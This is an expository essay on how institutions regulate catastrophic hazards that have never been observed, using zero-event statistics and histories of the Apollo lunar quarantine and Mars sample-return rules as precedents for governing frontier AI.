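# Planetary protection, collider safety reviews and gain-of-function oversight as precedents for regulating frontier AI

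## Hazards that have never been observed, and three attempts to regulate them

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping space missions from carrying harmful biological material between worlds. In collider safety reviews, physicists examine whether a new particle accelerator could cause a disaster. Gain-of-function oversight covers experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability, mostly the contested ones that make a pathogen more dangerous. The three fields have little science in common, but in each, an institution had to decide what to do about a catastrophe that had never happened. Governments and companies face the same kind of decision over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

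### Why accidents usually come first

Safety rules mostly follow accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later the Federal Aviation Act put civil aviation safety under a new independent agency, according to the official history of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested medicine dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. A US law passed in 1938 then required manufacturers to prove a drug safe before selling it.

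The bill that became that act had stalled in Congress for five years before public outcry over the deaths carried it through, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. So legislatures may not pass even a preventive rule until after a disaster. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites an extensive literature on how crises spur regulation.

Regulators can sometimes act before a full disaster by learning from precursors, which are smaller events that share some of the steps leading to the feared catastrophe. Aviation produces many of them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that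 safety data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time. The NTSB issued its 50 recommendations only after the crash.

Regulating by trial and error depends on having another chance after a failure. An unobserved hazard is a possible catastrophe of a kind nobody has ever recorded, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases. If the catastrophe is also large enough, the first one may leave no chance to try again.

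### Different reasons for an empty record

Some hazards have no record because the event has never occurred in any form. One example is backward contamination, meaning harm to Earth's life from organisms or material brought back from another world. Nobody has yet found life from another world, dangerous or harmless, so there is no mild case to extrapolate from. Biologists can reason from invasive species and infectious diseases on Earth, but those involve organisms that evolved here.

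In other cases, something like the event has already happened, in a milder form or without human involvement. When a natural process has produced it many times, that process is called a natural experiment. The standard example comes from the collider debate, in which physicists pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking planets and stars for billions of years. A natural experiment can supply far more trials than any laboratory could, but their value as evidence depends on how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones.

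The hardest case is an event that nobody would survive to study, such as the collider disaster some people feared would destroy the Earth. The fact that we are still here is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because any population able to look back over its own history will find no such catastrophe in it, whether the risk was large or small. For colliders, though, there may be other evidence, since similar collisions may already have occurred naturally on bodies whose survival we can check from a distance.

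Gain-of-function research fits the category of unobserved hazards less neatly than the other two cases. There are records of laboratory workers catching the pathogens they were studying, and of natural pandemics, but nobody has established that an experiment designed to make a pathogen more dangerous ever started a pandemic. An analyst can therefore count the early steps of the feared sequence but has to guess at the later ones. Most conceivable pandemics would also leave survivors to investigate, even if millions of people died.

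### What a clean record can show

Even if an activity has been carried out many times without a disaster, the probability of one may not be zero. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how large it could still be.

An upper bound on a probability is a figure the probability is unlikely to exceed, not an estimate of it. By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

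If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 1 in 20 when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n.

With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. If the true probability were higher, 1,000 trials would have had less than a 5% chance of passing without an event. The true probability could be anywhere below the bound, including one in a trillion. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same probability of an event. Before the first mission or the first run of a new machine, n is zero and the rule provides no bound.

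A medical example shows how far apart a bound and an estimate can be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one had been given to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, while the best-fitting estimate is zero. Neither figure is much use to a doctor choosing between the agents.

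Winkler and colleagues instead used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution expressing beliefs held before seeing the data) and updates it. Their prior gave the new agent the same average risk as the old one, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients had no reaction, the average fell to an estimate of 0.022%, while the rule-of-three bound is about eighty times larger.

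This works because the old agent gave them a starting point. Without one, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of prior. When Winkler and colleagues tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the Bayesian version of the 95% bound for the contrast agent ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. With only ten patients, it ranged from almost zero to 23.8%. An unobserved hazard usually resembles the ten-patient case, because there have been few trials or none and there is no older version of the same thing with a known failure rate.

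The rule-of-three bound is often the cautious figure to use, but not always. The newborn daughter of one of those statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the bound for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the three statisticians' preferred estimate gave 5.3%. The bound understated the chance that she was ill because it overstated the chance of a false positive. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. Their guidance applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved effect seem more frequent than it is.

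### Why 0.3% is not reassuring

A bound of 0.3% on the probability might be enough if the harm were a passing rash, but greater harms call for a lower bound, because expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths in the first case and only a few millionths of a death in the second, even if the fire would kill a family of four.

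If the feared event would kill eight billion people, and its true probability were at the 0.3% bound set by the thousand clean trials, each further trial would carry an expected loss of 24 million lives. The true probability may be vastly lower, but the clean record isn't long enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one expected death per trial would take about 24 billion trials without an accident, and no laboratory or space agency will ever have such a record of its own. This is why natural experiments are appealing, as are theoretical arguments that don't rely on counting trials.

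If a tiny probability justifies precaution whenever the claimed harm is big enough, anyone can block anything by describing a sufficiently awful outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment that draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that the problem has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply is less help with Moon dust or particle collisions, where many of the scientists who took part in the reviews thought disaster extremely unlikely, and someone still has to decide how small a probability is acceptable.

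### The tragedy of the uncommons

Even when calculations support taking precautions, people may not take any. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) describes the neglect of rare extreme risks that nobody has experienced. Societies facing these risks lack the experience that can help them organise to stop the more familiar tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource each gain by taking a little more and together ruin it.

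Part of the explanation is psychological. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and these risks have no examples, a problem Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic. People also experience mass numbing, which means their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and billions of victims may move them less than one named person in danger. The rest of the explanation is about incentives. A lawsuit or a fine deters a company only if the company expects to be around to pay it. Neither is a deterrent against a catastrophe that would wipe out the company's assets, and perhaps the courts as well, which Wiener calls underdeterrence.

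Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty, which its advocates usually cite. This seems right. We accept plenty of uncertain new products because a bad one can be withdrawn. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about uncommons risks, whereas the reverse is usual with familiar dangers. Colliders fit that claim poorly, since much of the alarm came from outside physics. He also recognises that a rule against one catastrophe can raise the odds of another. Stopping research on dangerous influenza strains, for instance, might leave the world slower to recognise one that arises naturally.

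If penalties after the event deter nobody, a regulator has to be able to stop the activity beforehand. Here, the operator is whoever flies the mission, runs the machine or does the experiment, and a binding rule is a requirement that someone else can enforce by law, funding or veto. Advice from a respected committee isn't binding in this sense, though it can change what operators do, sometimes a great deal.

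### The three fields

In the 1960s, as the United States prepared to land people on the Moon, public health agencies and some scientists feared that returning crews might bring back microbes that could cause disease or upset ecosystems on Earth. They pressed NASA to quarantine the astronauts, and NASA eventually did. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires member states to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. The US National Academies point out in *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) that this duty is legally binding, while the detailed standards come from COSPAR, an international scientific committee whose documents are persuasive but have no legal force. Plans to bring rock and soil back from Mars have since revived the concern about bringing back microbes.

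The collider dispute began in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Critics asked whether the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of quark matter that they feared could convert ordinary matter on contact. Others worried about microscopic black holes, and those fears grew before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. As Ord and colleagues observe, the simple remedy for anyone who believed the fears was not to turn the machine on. The laboratories themselves decided whether to do so, after asking physicists to review the danger, and opponents took the matter to court.

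Gain-of-function research became a public controversy in 2011, when it became known that two groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. Critics feared that a laboratory escape or a malicious copy of the work could start a pandemic, while supporters expected it to help identify dangerous strains early. The US government, which had funded the research, acted mainly through its control of funding. In 2014 it paused funding for some such experiments, and it has revised its rules several times since.

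### The question for frontier AI

AI systems have failed in ordinary use, and developers have learned from the failures. But AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries the people calling for regulation, and they and their critics disagree partly about whether the smaller failures are precursors of one. Kolt (2024), who writes about "algorithmic black swans", adds that high-impact risks from AI are hard to predict because progress in the technology is hard to predict, and new abilities and harms sometimes appear without warning. This unpredictability also makes the rule of three less reassuring. Each new model differs from the last, so a series of safe releases is not a run of independent trials of the same thing.

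Someone still has to decide what to do, even when the probabilities are uncertain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this situation to that of the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on. In risk management generally, probabilities are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgement. Doing nothing is also a choice that needs justifying. Biological tests, engineering limits, physical theory and accident statistics each substituted for a record of catastrophes in at least one of the three older fields. Which of these kinds of evidence exist for frontier AI, and which features of the rules built on them would still work there?

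## The lunar quarantine: tests, rules and the archival record

NASA's first plans for collecting Moon rocks, in 1959, included no precautions against organisms in them. By July 1969 the agency had a sealed laboratory in Houston, a testing protocol more than 500 pages long, and a federal regulation that allowed it to detain anyone who had touched an astronaut back from the Moon. No lunar microbe had been found, and most scientists doubted that any existed.

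### From a warning to a laboratory

The idea of a quarantine came from the Space Science Board, a National Academy of Sciences panel that advised NASA. In 1960 it proposed that NASA and other agencies set up a committee on interplanetary quarantine. Two years later, biologists at a summer study in Iowa wrote that bringing destructive organisms to Earth "could be a disaster". They recommended quarantining astronauts, spacecraft and samples, but acknowledged that scientists disagreed about whether extraterrestrial life existed. Neither warning had much effect on NASA's plans. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an online edition of NASA's history of the lunar landings, the danger seemed remote and nobody at the agency spoke for the life sciences.

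In July 1964 the board brought together officials from NASA, the Public Health Service, and the agriculture and wildlife agencies. They concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that returning astronauts should spend at least three weeks in isolation. They added that negative data would not prove there was no extraterrestrial life, only that nobody had found it. Someone at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence. The jibe was fair, because no result could justify ending the precaution if none could count as evidence against the hazard.

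Houston's scientists also had a serious argument, which the geologist Elbert King made at a meeting in September 1965. The lunar surface had no air or water and was constantly exposed to ultraviolet light, solar particles and violent temperature swings. King said later that anyone trying to design a sterile surface would come up with something like it. He wanted strict isolation only for samples from deeper down. James Goddard, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived anywhere on the Moon, for example in sheltered places, and nobody could. Goddard said an effective quarantine would be worth having even at $50 million, and health officials made clear that they would not let the astronauts into the country if NASA handled them as it had handled earlier crews.

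That threat helped get a quarantine laboratory built. In February 1964, engineers proposed a clean room ten feet square to keep the samples pure. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001) traces how this grew into plans for an 86,000-square-foot Lunar Receiving Laboratory that also had to contain any lunar organisms. Congress supplied $8.1 million of the $9.1 million NASA wanted for construction. George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told a House subcommittee in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he put it at one in a billion, a tenfold change that Carter treats as unexplained.

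About 3.4 billion people were alive in 1966. If contamination from the Moon would have killed them all, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of it meant an expected loss of 34 lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance meant 3.4. Neither probability was calculated from observed cases, but the expected losses show why people who thought the danger far-fetched might still pay for a laboratory.

### Who could overrule NASA

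The departments responsible for health, agriculture and the interior all claimed legal authority over whatever came back from the Moon. NASA offered them seats on an advisory committee, but they insisted on dropping "advisory" from its name. The resulting Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC) began work in early 1966 under David Sencer, who had succeeded Goddard in Atlanta. Its terms of reference gave it eleven members: six from NASA, two from the Public Health Service, and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy sent Wolf Vishniac, a biologist at the University of Rochester.

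NASA and the regulators took until August 1967 to agree in writing what each side could do. Robinson (1970) reprints the full agreement in *Contamination of Earth's Ecosystem by Extraterrestrial Matter*. A regulator had to consult the other agencies before acting, unless the committee had already recommended the action unanimously. This is looser than Carter's reading, in which the regulators could take no action that might affect the missions unless every agency on the committee, including NASA, recommended it. NASA had to consult the other agencies before it changed the isolation procedures or the laboratory's containment tests, or released anyone or anything from quarantine, unless the outside members had unanimously recommended the step.

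NASA had to consult the committee, a much weaker requirement than getting its permission. If something unexpected happened, a NASA official in charge of any part of a mission could act first and consult afterwards. NASA also approved the committee's agendas, and the committee would expire in March 1968 unless NASA's administrator extended it.

So the ICBC had no veto, but its members had their own departments' statutory powers, above all the Public Health Service's power to keep communicable diseases out of the country. That power was the closest thing to a binding rule on NASA, but using it would have meant either refusing to certify the laboratory, which might have delayed the Moon landing, or turning the crew away when they returned.

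NASA wrote the regulation last. *Extraterrestrial Exposure* (1969), part 1211 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 launched. NASA skipped the usual public notice, calling it impracticable. The rule applied to anyone who had touched the Moon, anyone who had touched that person, and each further person in the chain of contact. NASA could quarantine them on probable cause, with or without a hearing. Wilful violators faced a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. Even if a court ordered someone's release from quarantine, NASA's staff could not comply unless the administrator and the agency's chief lawyer approved.

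Robinson, a lawyer, thought officials discovered at the last moment that the other departments lacked the legal power to impose the quarantine. In his account, NASA then issued its own rules instead of asking Congress for authority. NASA cited Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty among its legal grounds, but Robinson doubted that those grounds were sufficient. He was also troubled that the United States had consulted other countries so little, since the capsule would come down in international waters.

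Part 1211 did little to restrain NASA, the operator. Technicians and members of the public could go to prison for violating it, but NASA's administrator decided "in his discretion" when a quarantine began, how long it lasted and whom it covered.

### Testing for an unknown organism

Biologists had to design a test for possible lunar organisms whose chemistry and behavior were unknown. NASA hired Baylor College of Medicine in Houston to write the procedure. Technicians would first examine lunar material under microscopes and try to grow organisms from it, both with and without oxygen. They would then expose living things to the material, including plants, eggs, tissue cultures, amphibians, invertebrates, and both ordinary and germ-free animals. If nothing suspicious appeared, NASA could release the samples within 30 days of their arrival.

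In February 1967 Vishniac pointed out that if the astronauts had to leave the Moon in a hurry, the only lunar material they brought home might be the dust they had breathed in. If they returned with more than that but less than a full load, the tests could use up everything other scientists wanted to study. Vishniac also argued that if extraterrestrial organisms existed, continued exploration of the planets would eventually bring them to Earth despite any precautions. He therefore wanted the tests to look only for infectious organisms that were a clear danger, not for life in general. The committee came to agree, and chose a few well-understood species for the tests that were sensitive enough to give quick results.

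This made the protocol workable, but a search for infections could miss organisms that infected nobody and simply outgrew life on Earth, the way crabgrass takes over a lawn. The 1964 conference had worried about those too. And if the arrival of alien microbes was inevitable, as Vishniac believed, a quarantine could only delay it, though the delay might still be very valuable. According to *Cosmic luck*, Scoles's newspaper report on more recent archival research, the scientists at the conference expected containment to fail eventually and hoped to slow the microbes until somebody developed a countermeasure.

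In June 1967 the committee decided that the quarantine tests needed 1.2 kg of Moon rock. A scientific conference had recommended using no more than 5% of the lunar material for these tests. To stay within that limit, a mission had to bring back at least 24 kg, which was roughly the planned load. Apollo 11 brought back less. Carter gives about 33 pounds (15 kg), while NASA's usual figure is nearly 22 kg. The 5% limit would have allowed 0.75 kg for testing on Carter's figure and 1.1 kg on NASA's.

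Even testing the full 1.2 kg could not rule out much by itself. Suppose the tests could detect a single organism anywhere in the sample, and any organisms were scattered through the rock at random. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,200 grams puts a 95% upper bound of 3/1,200 per gram on their density, or one organism in every 400 grams. At that density, the remaining 22.8 kg would contain about 57 organisms, and since microbes multiply, one might be enough to cause contamination. A larger sample would have lowered the bound, but not to zero. The test results therefore had to be combined with what King had said about conditions on the Moon.

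The crew's quarantine period was 21 days from their first exposure to lunar material. An illness with a longer incubation period would not have appeared until after their release. By the end of that summer the committee had also agreed on how to handle doubtful results. If an astronaut's health changed, doctors would look for the cause, and a non-infectious condition or a known microbe from Earth would not extend the quarantine. If they found no cause, the question of release would go to a NASA medical team. The committee could release doubtful samples on condition that they were sterilised first or studied only behind a biological barrier. Otherwise the laboratory could keep them until every agency concerned was satisfied that they were harmless.

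### The dispute over the filter

All of this assumed the astronauts and rocks would reach Houston without contaminating anything on the way. The safest plan was to hoist the unopened capsule onto a ship and lead the crew out through a plastic tunnel. In October 1966, according to the National Research Council's *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* (2002), planners found that no American aircraft carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule with the men inside in high seas, and recovery staff were afraid of dropping it. They decided that a swimmer would open the hatch in the water and pass in sealed overalls with respirators, which the crew would wear until they reached an isolation trailer on the ship. The ICBC accepted this on the understanding that the cabin's air system would have removed any airborne microbes during the flight home.

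In early 1968 the committee reopened the matter, to Houston's surprise. Its main concern was a ventilation valve that would circulate air through the floating capsule and blow it out over the sea. That October the committee insisted that NASA develop a biological filter for the valve, with an extra fan to keep the air moving. Houston had rejected such a filter two years earlier, saying that an effective one would choke the ventilation and that fitting it to a capsule in rough water would endanger the swimmers. Deke Slayton, the astronaut who directed flight crew operations, said that with a filter, carbon dioxide would rise to dangerous levels and the cabin would become intolerably hot within about ten minutes.

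The capsule would also vent its air straight into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet on the way down. NASA studied a filter for that too and rejected it because it would weigh 30 pounds.

Vishniac thought opening and venting the capsule made the rest of the quarantine pointless. In March 1969 he wrote to Houston's director that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop". At the end of that month the committee reviewed a recovery rehearsal and concluded that the procedure broke containment.

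Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, on 7 April to protest that venting the capsule and letting the crew out at sea violated the whole concept of containment. If lunar organisms escaped at that point, he warned, the rest of an elaborate and expensive quarantine would be useless, and NASA could expect severe criticism from scientists and the public. The Apollo Explorer history recounts that he also told Paine the committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing but decided against it. The committee asked NASA to fit a filter on all later missions, and on the first only if that would not delay the launch. It would accept the "theoretical risk" for the first flight, provided the crew followed strict housekeeping rules to keep dust out of the cabin.

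Carter attributes this to Sencer not wanting to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. Sencer was tougher about the laboratory, which the regulators still had to certify. In another letter to Paine the same day, he listed 22 things NASA had to do before certification.

NASA's engineers quickly looked again at the filter and at strengthening the capsule so that a ship could lift it with the crew inside. In May a Houston manager, Richard Johnston, proposed to the committee that the cabin be kept cleaner as an alternative. The astronauts would brush and vacuum off the dust before leaving the lunar module, and gas would flow from the command module towards it while they moved across. During the 63-hour journey home, the canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would also trap particles in the air. The committee agreed to do without the filter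 on the first flight but still wanted one for the second. It approved the recovery plan by telephone on 19 May.

NASA was confident in those canisters. It said in its press kit, which Robinson quotes, that after 63 hours the share of the original contamination left would be 10⁻⁹⁰. To achieve that, the filters would have to remove nine-tenths of the remaining particles every 42 minutes, 90 times in a row. The figure can only apply to particles that stay in the air until they reach a filter. Dust sticks to surfaces, and a few grains on a sleeve would far exceed the share NASA predicted. The National Research Council's history says the committee's original reasoning about the cabin air had discounted lunar dust.

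Houston's refusal still had some justification. In 1961 the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his capsule sank. Suffocation, overheating and a dropped capsule were dangers engineers could describe, unlike a lunar microbe. Under NASA's guidelines, preserving human life took priority over maintaining quarantine, and most people would probably have agreed, given how unlikely lunar life seemed.

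An expected-loss calculation is less favorable to NASA. Suppose, for illustration, that lifting the sealed capsule carried a 1% chance of killing all three men, an expected loss of 0.03 lives. If a catastrophe would kill 3.4 billion people, that risk is worth taking to lower its probability by more than about one in a hundred billion. Even the smaller of Mueller's two figures was about a hundred times that. So on NASA's own numbers, a low probability alone did not settle the question, at least if contamination would have been as bad as the pessimists feared.

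The stronger defence is that a sealed capsule would have helped only if the laboratory in Houston could contain any organisms inside it. If it could not, the astronauts would have run the extra risk for very little benefit. Vishniac had made the reverse argument, that a leak at sea made the laboratory pointless.

### Leaks in Houston

The laboratory leaked during testing. At a rehearsal in October 1968, participants reported 82 faults. In December, a team led by John Hodge found 140 deficiencies and called the management "generally sloppy". During a month-long simulation in March 1969, none of the individual laboratories completed its work without a break in containment.

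Many of the worst problems came from a vacuum chamber in which technicians handled the rocks through built-in gloves. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023), an environmental historian's study of the archives, found that the gloves cracked and leaked under the pressure difference. The vacuum was meant to protect the rocks in case they reacted with air, but it turned out to do them no particular good. For later missions NASA built cabinets filled with nitrogen at slightly above the outside pressure, so that any leak would blow outwards, protecting the samples but exposing the technicians to whatever escaped.

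Hodge proposed testing whether the building could hold a real pathogen by releasing the bacterium that causes Q fever, which puts people out of action for several days but seldom kills them. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the ICBC also advised against using such a hazardous agent. According to CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023), Degroot thinks the test would have spurred NASA to prepare properly, but at the risk of making thousands of its employees ill just before the landing. The managers' refusal was understandable, but it meant that nobody tested the containment with a live agent.

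The certification was not much more thorough. A team from the committee inspected the laboratory in May 1969, but nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes the team asked for. Managers certified their own test areas as ready, and the last of them signed less than 24 hours before the capsule splashed down.

The mission then had its own breaches. The astronauts found seawater inside their isolation garments, which suggests that the garments leaked. A technician unpacking film got Moon dust on his hand from a magazine that had fallen on the lunar surface, and he and four colleagues had to join the crew in quarantine. Carter counts six laboratory workers quarantined after two breaks in containment. Degroot, whose findings Scoles reports, puts the number of workers exposed at 24 and says the public heard little about the failures. After Apollo 12, a cut glove exposed 11 people,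 who overfilled the crew quarters. Some others avoided quarantine by leaving the area before the guards arrived.

In 2002 a National Research Council committee preparing for the return of samples from Mars judged the lunar quarantine a failure. If the rocks had contained lethal organisms, the committee wrote in *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples*, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It also found that many breaches inside the laboratory went unreported. Many of the scientists and technicians thought it obvious that the Moon was sterile and knew about the open hatch in the Pacific, so they saw little reason to put up with so much inconvenience in Houston. The laboratory's manager until 1970 had made it clear that he considered quarantine a waste of time and money.

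The compromise over the capsule had an important drawback that the argument about crew safety left out. NASA had good reasons for making an exception at sea, but the exception weakened discipline on land, among people who had to follow the rules for weeks without ever seeing the danger. The National Research Council's committee concluded that staff need more than orders to observe a quarantine; they also need a plan without obvious gaps and an explanation they believe.

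The emergency exemption was another weakness in the quarantine. Under the guidelines, staff would break quarantine if an astronaut had a medical crisis that the laboratory could not handle. A lunar infection could have caused such a crisis, and moving the astronaut to a hospital could then have spread the infection.

NASA's public statements are harder to defend than its decision about the filter. In December 1968, the same month Hodge's team reported the 140 deficiencies, two Houston officials told the press that NASA was taking every precaution. Degroot's research shows that officials knew the quarantine would probably fail against a real lunar organism but oversold it anyway. The ICBC knew about the faults and could argue with NASA about them, but the public had no chance to judge whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

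Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Three weeks without an outbreak are no evidence that the laboratory could have prevented one, because there were no lunar organisms to contain. The lists of faults and exposed workers are much more informative. They are direct evidence of how well the containment worked, because a glove tears in the same way whether or not there is a microbe behind it. They don't show how likely lunar life was, or what it would have done after escaping. The National Research Council's claim that the Earth would have been infected assumes that a lunar organism could survive here, but it might have died in the sea.

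### How the quarantine ended

Neither the test animals nor the crew showed any sign of infection, and some plants grew better with lunar dust than without it. The astronauts left quarantine as planned on 11 August 1969, and NASA began distributing samples to researchers a month later. Each crew's quarantine had a clear ending condition, a finding stated in advance that allows the authorities to lift a precaution. The condition was three weeks of good health and clean biological tests.

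Deciding when to stop quarantining crews altogether was harder. In January 1970, after two landings, the ICBC reviewed what the missions had revealed about conditions on the Moon, which had probably been the same for billions of years. Its members concluded that crews no longer needed quarantine but wanted biological testing of the samples to continue. The Space Science Board generally agreed but wanted to keep the quarantine for Apollo 13, because that crew was going to the highlands and the first two had landed on the dark plains called maria. The board thought later crews should be quarantined only if their landing site differed in a relevant way.

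An explosion on the way to the Moon prevented Apollo 13 from landing. According to the Apollo Explorer history, NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because that crew would collect a deep core, and material from far below the surface might differ from material on top. King had made a similar distinction in 1965, when he wanted strict precautions only for deeper samples. The Apollo 14 crew stayed well, the tests found nothing, and NASA ended the quarantine of both crews and samples in late April 1971.

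Three clean missions were too few to justify ending the quarantine on their own. Setting (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p = 0.63, so three missions without lunar life are compatible with a chance of up to 63% that the next would find some. The decision makes sense only because the samples also supported a physical explanation of why the Moon should be sterile, and because the missions checked the places where that explanation was weakest. By 1971 the ICBC and the board had continued the quarantine twice, each time because they had a specific reason to think the next samples might differ from the last. Once Apollo 14 had returned safely, they had no such reason left and ended the quarantine, although they had not proved that there was no life on the Moon. The 1964 conference had called such proof impossible.

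The regulation lasted longer than the quarantine. Sources disagree about whether it lapsed in 1977 or 1991. NASA revoked part 1211 in 1977, but the text still appeared in the January 1991 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations and was formally removed later that year. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, now marks the part number as reserved.

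## Mars samples: a numerical limit on the chance of release

Every sample that space agencies have brought back since Apollo came from somewhere scientists regard as lifeless, such as an asteroid, a comet or the Moon. The surface of Mars is dry, cold and heavily irradiated, but it had liquid water billions of years ago, and nobody can rule out that something survives there. Agencies that want to bring back Martian rock therefore face the same problem NASA did in the 1960s. Europe has responded with a numerical limit on the chance that any Martian material escapes.

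### From a treaty to an engineering requirement

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is binding but very general. It requires states to adopt "appropriate measures" against contamination where necessary, but lets them decide which measures are appropriate and when they are needed.

COSPAR's latest policy (2026) sorts missions into five categories by where they go and what they do there. A probe to Io, a volcanic moon of Jupiter, is in Category I and needs little more than documentation. A Mars lander is in Category IV and may carry at most half a million bacterial spores. Category V is for missions that bring something back to Earth. If scientists agree that a place has no life of its own, as they now do about the Moon, its samples are unrestricted.

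Samples from Mars always count as restricted Earth return, which means they must stay contained until they are sterilised or tests show they are safe. The returning spacecraft must not crash. If the containers seem to have failed on the way home and the ground crew cannot sterilise the contents, the mission should abandon the samples and keep the spacecraft away from Earth and the Moon.

None of this is law, and COSPAR does not enforce it. Space agencies appoint about half the members of its planetary protection panel, which reviews individual missions only on request. COSPAR says on the panel's page that the national or international authority responsible for a mission under the treaty is also responsible for certifying that it complies.

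The rules start to constrain a project when an agency adopts them. NASA's procedures make protecting Earth's biosphere the highest priority on any restricted return. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a planetary protection officer with a mandate from its director general to check that missions comply. Such officers can create difficulties for a project, but they work for the agency running it. Only a government can impose binding rules, through its budget or its licences.

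The treaty also covers private missions indirectly. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise it. A company that flew to Mars would therefore be bound by the conditions its own government set, which could be less strict than those NASA or ESA sets for itself.

### A limit on release, not on harm

ESA's August 2019 requirement limits the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more in diameter into Earth's environment to one in a million over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. Most viruses are larger than 0.01 micrometres. "Particle" includes bits of the spacecraft exposed to Martian material. The limit covers a century because parts of the spacecraft will stay in space and could hit the Earth decades later.

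Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a Mars sample will cause harm. It is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the sample holds a living organism) × P(release) × P(the organism does harm once released)

Two of these probabilities depend on Martian biology, about which there are no data. The probability of release depends on seals, heat shields and trajectories, which engineers can test. Since the other two probabilities can't be more than 1, the release probability is an upper bound on the probability of harm. Engineers can therefore design a capsule to meet the requirement without first knowing what Martian life is like.

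Anyone who thinks a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of release is strict enough is still making a judgement about Martian life. If the samples were certain to contain an organism that would kill all eight billion people once it escaped, a mission exactly at the limit would have an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which few people would accept. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the samples held such an organism, the expected loss would be 0.008 lives.

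The figures come from a 2012 study by the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026), a presentation for ESA, summarises the study's reasoning. The foundation recommended containing anything down to 0.05 micrometres, less than half the diameter of the smallest free-living microbe observed. It set the limit on the chance of release at one in a million to match international standards for biosafety and risk management. NASA had already used the same probability in a 1999 draft requirement for an earlier Mars project. Neither organisation derived the number from an analysis of how much damage a Martian organism might do.

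ESA's limit of 0.01 micrometres is stricter than the foundation's 0.05, but under a note to the requirement, ESA may tolerate the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres. This applies only if trying to contain the smallest particles would make the whole system less reliable, independent reviewers agree, and nothing better is achievable at reasonable cost. Engineers on the joint NASA and ESA mission used the larger size.

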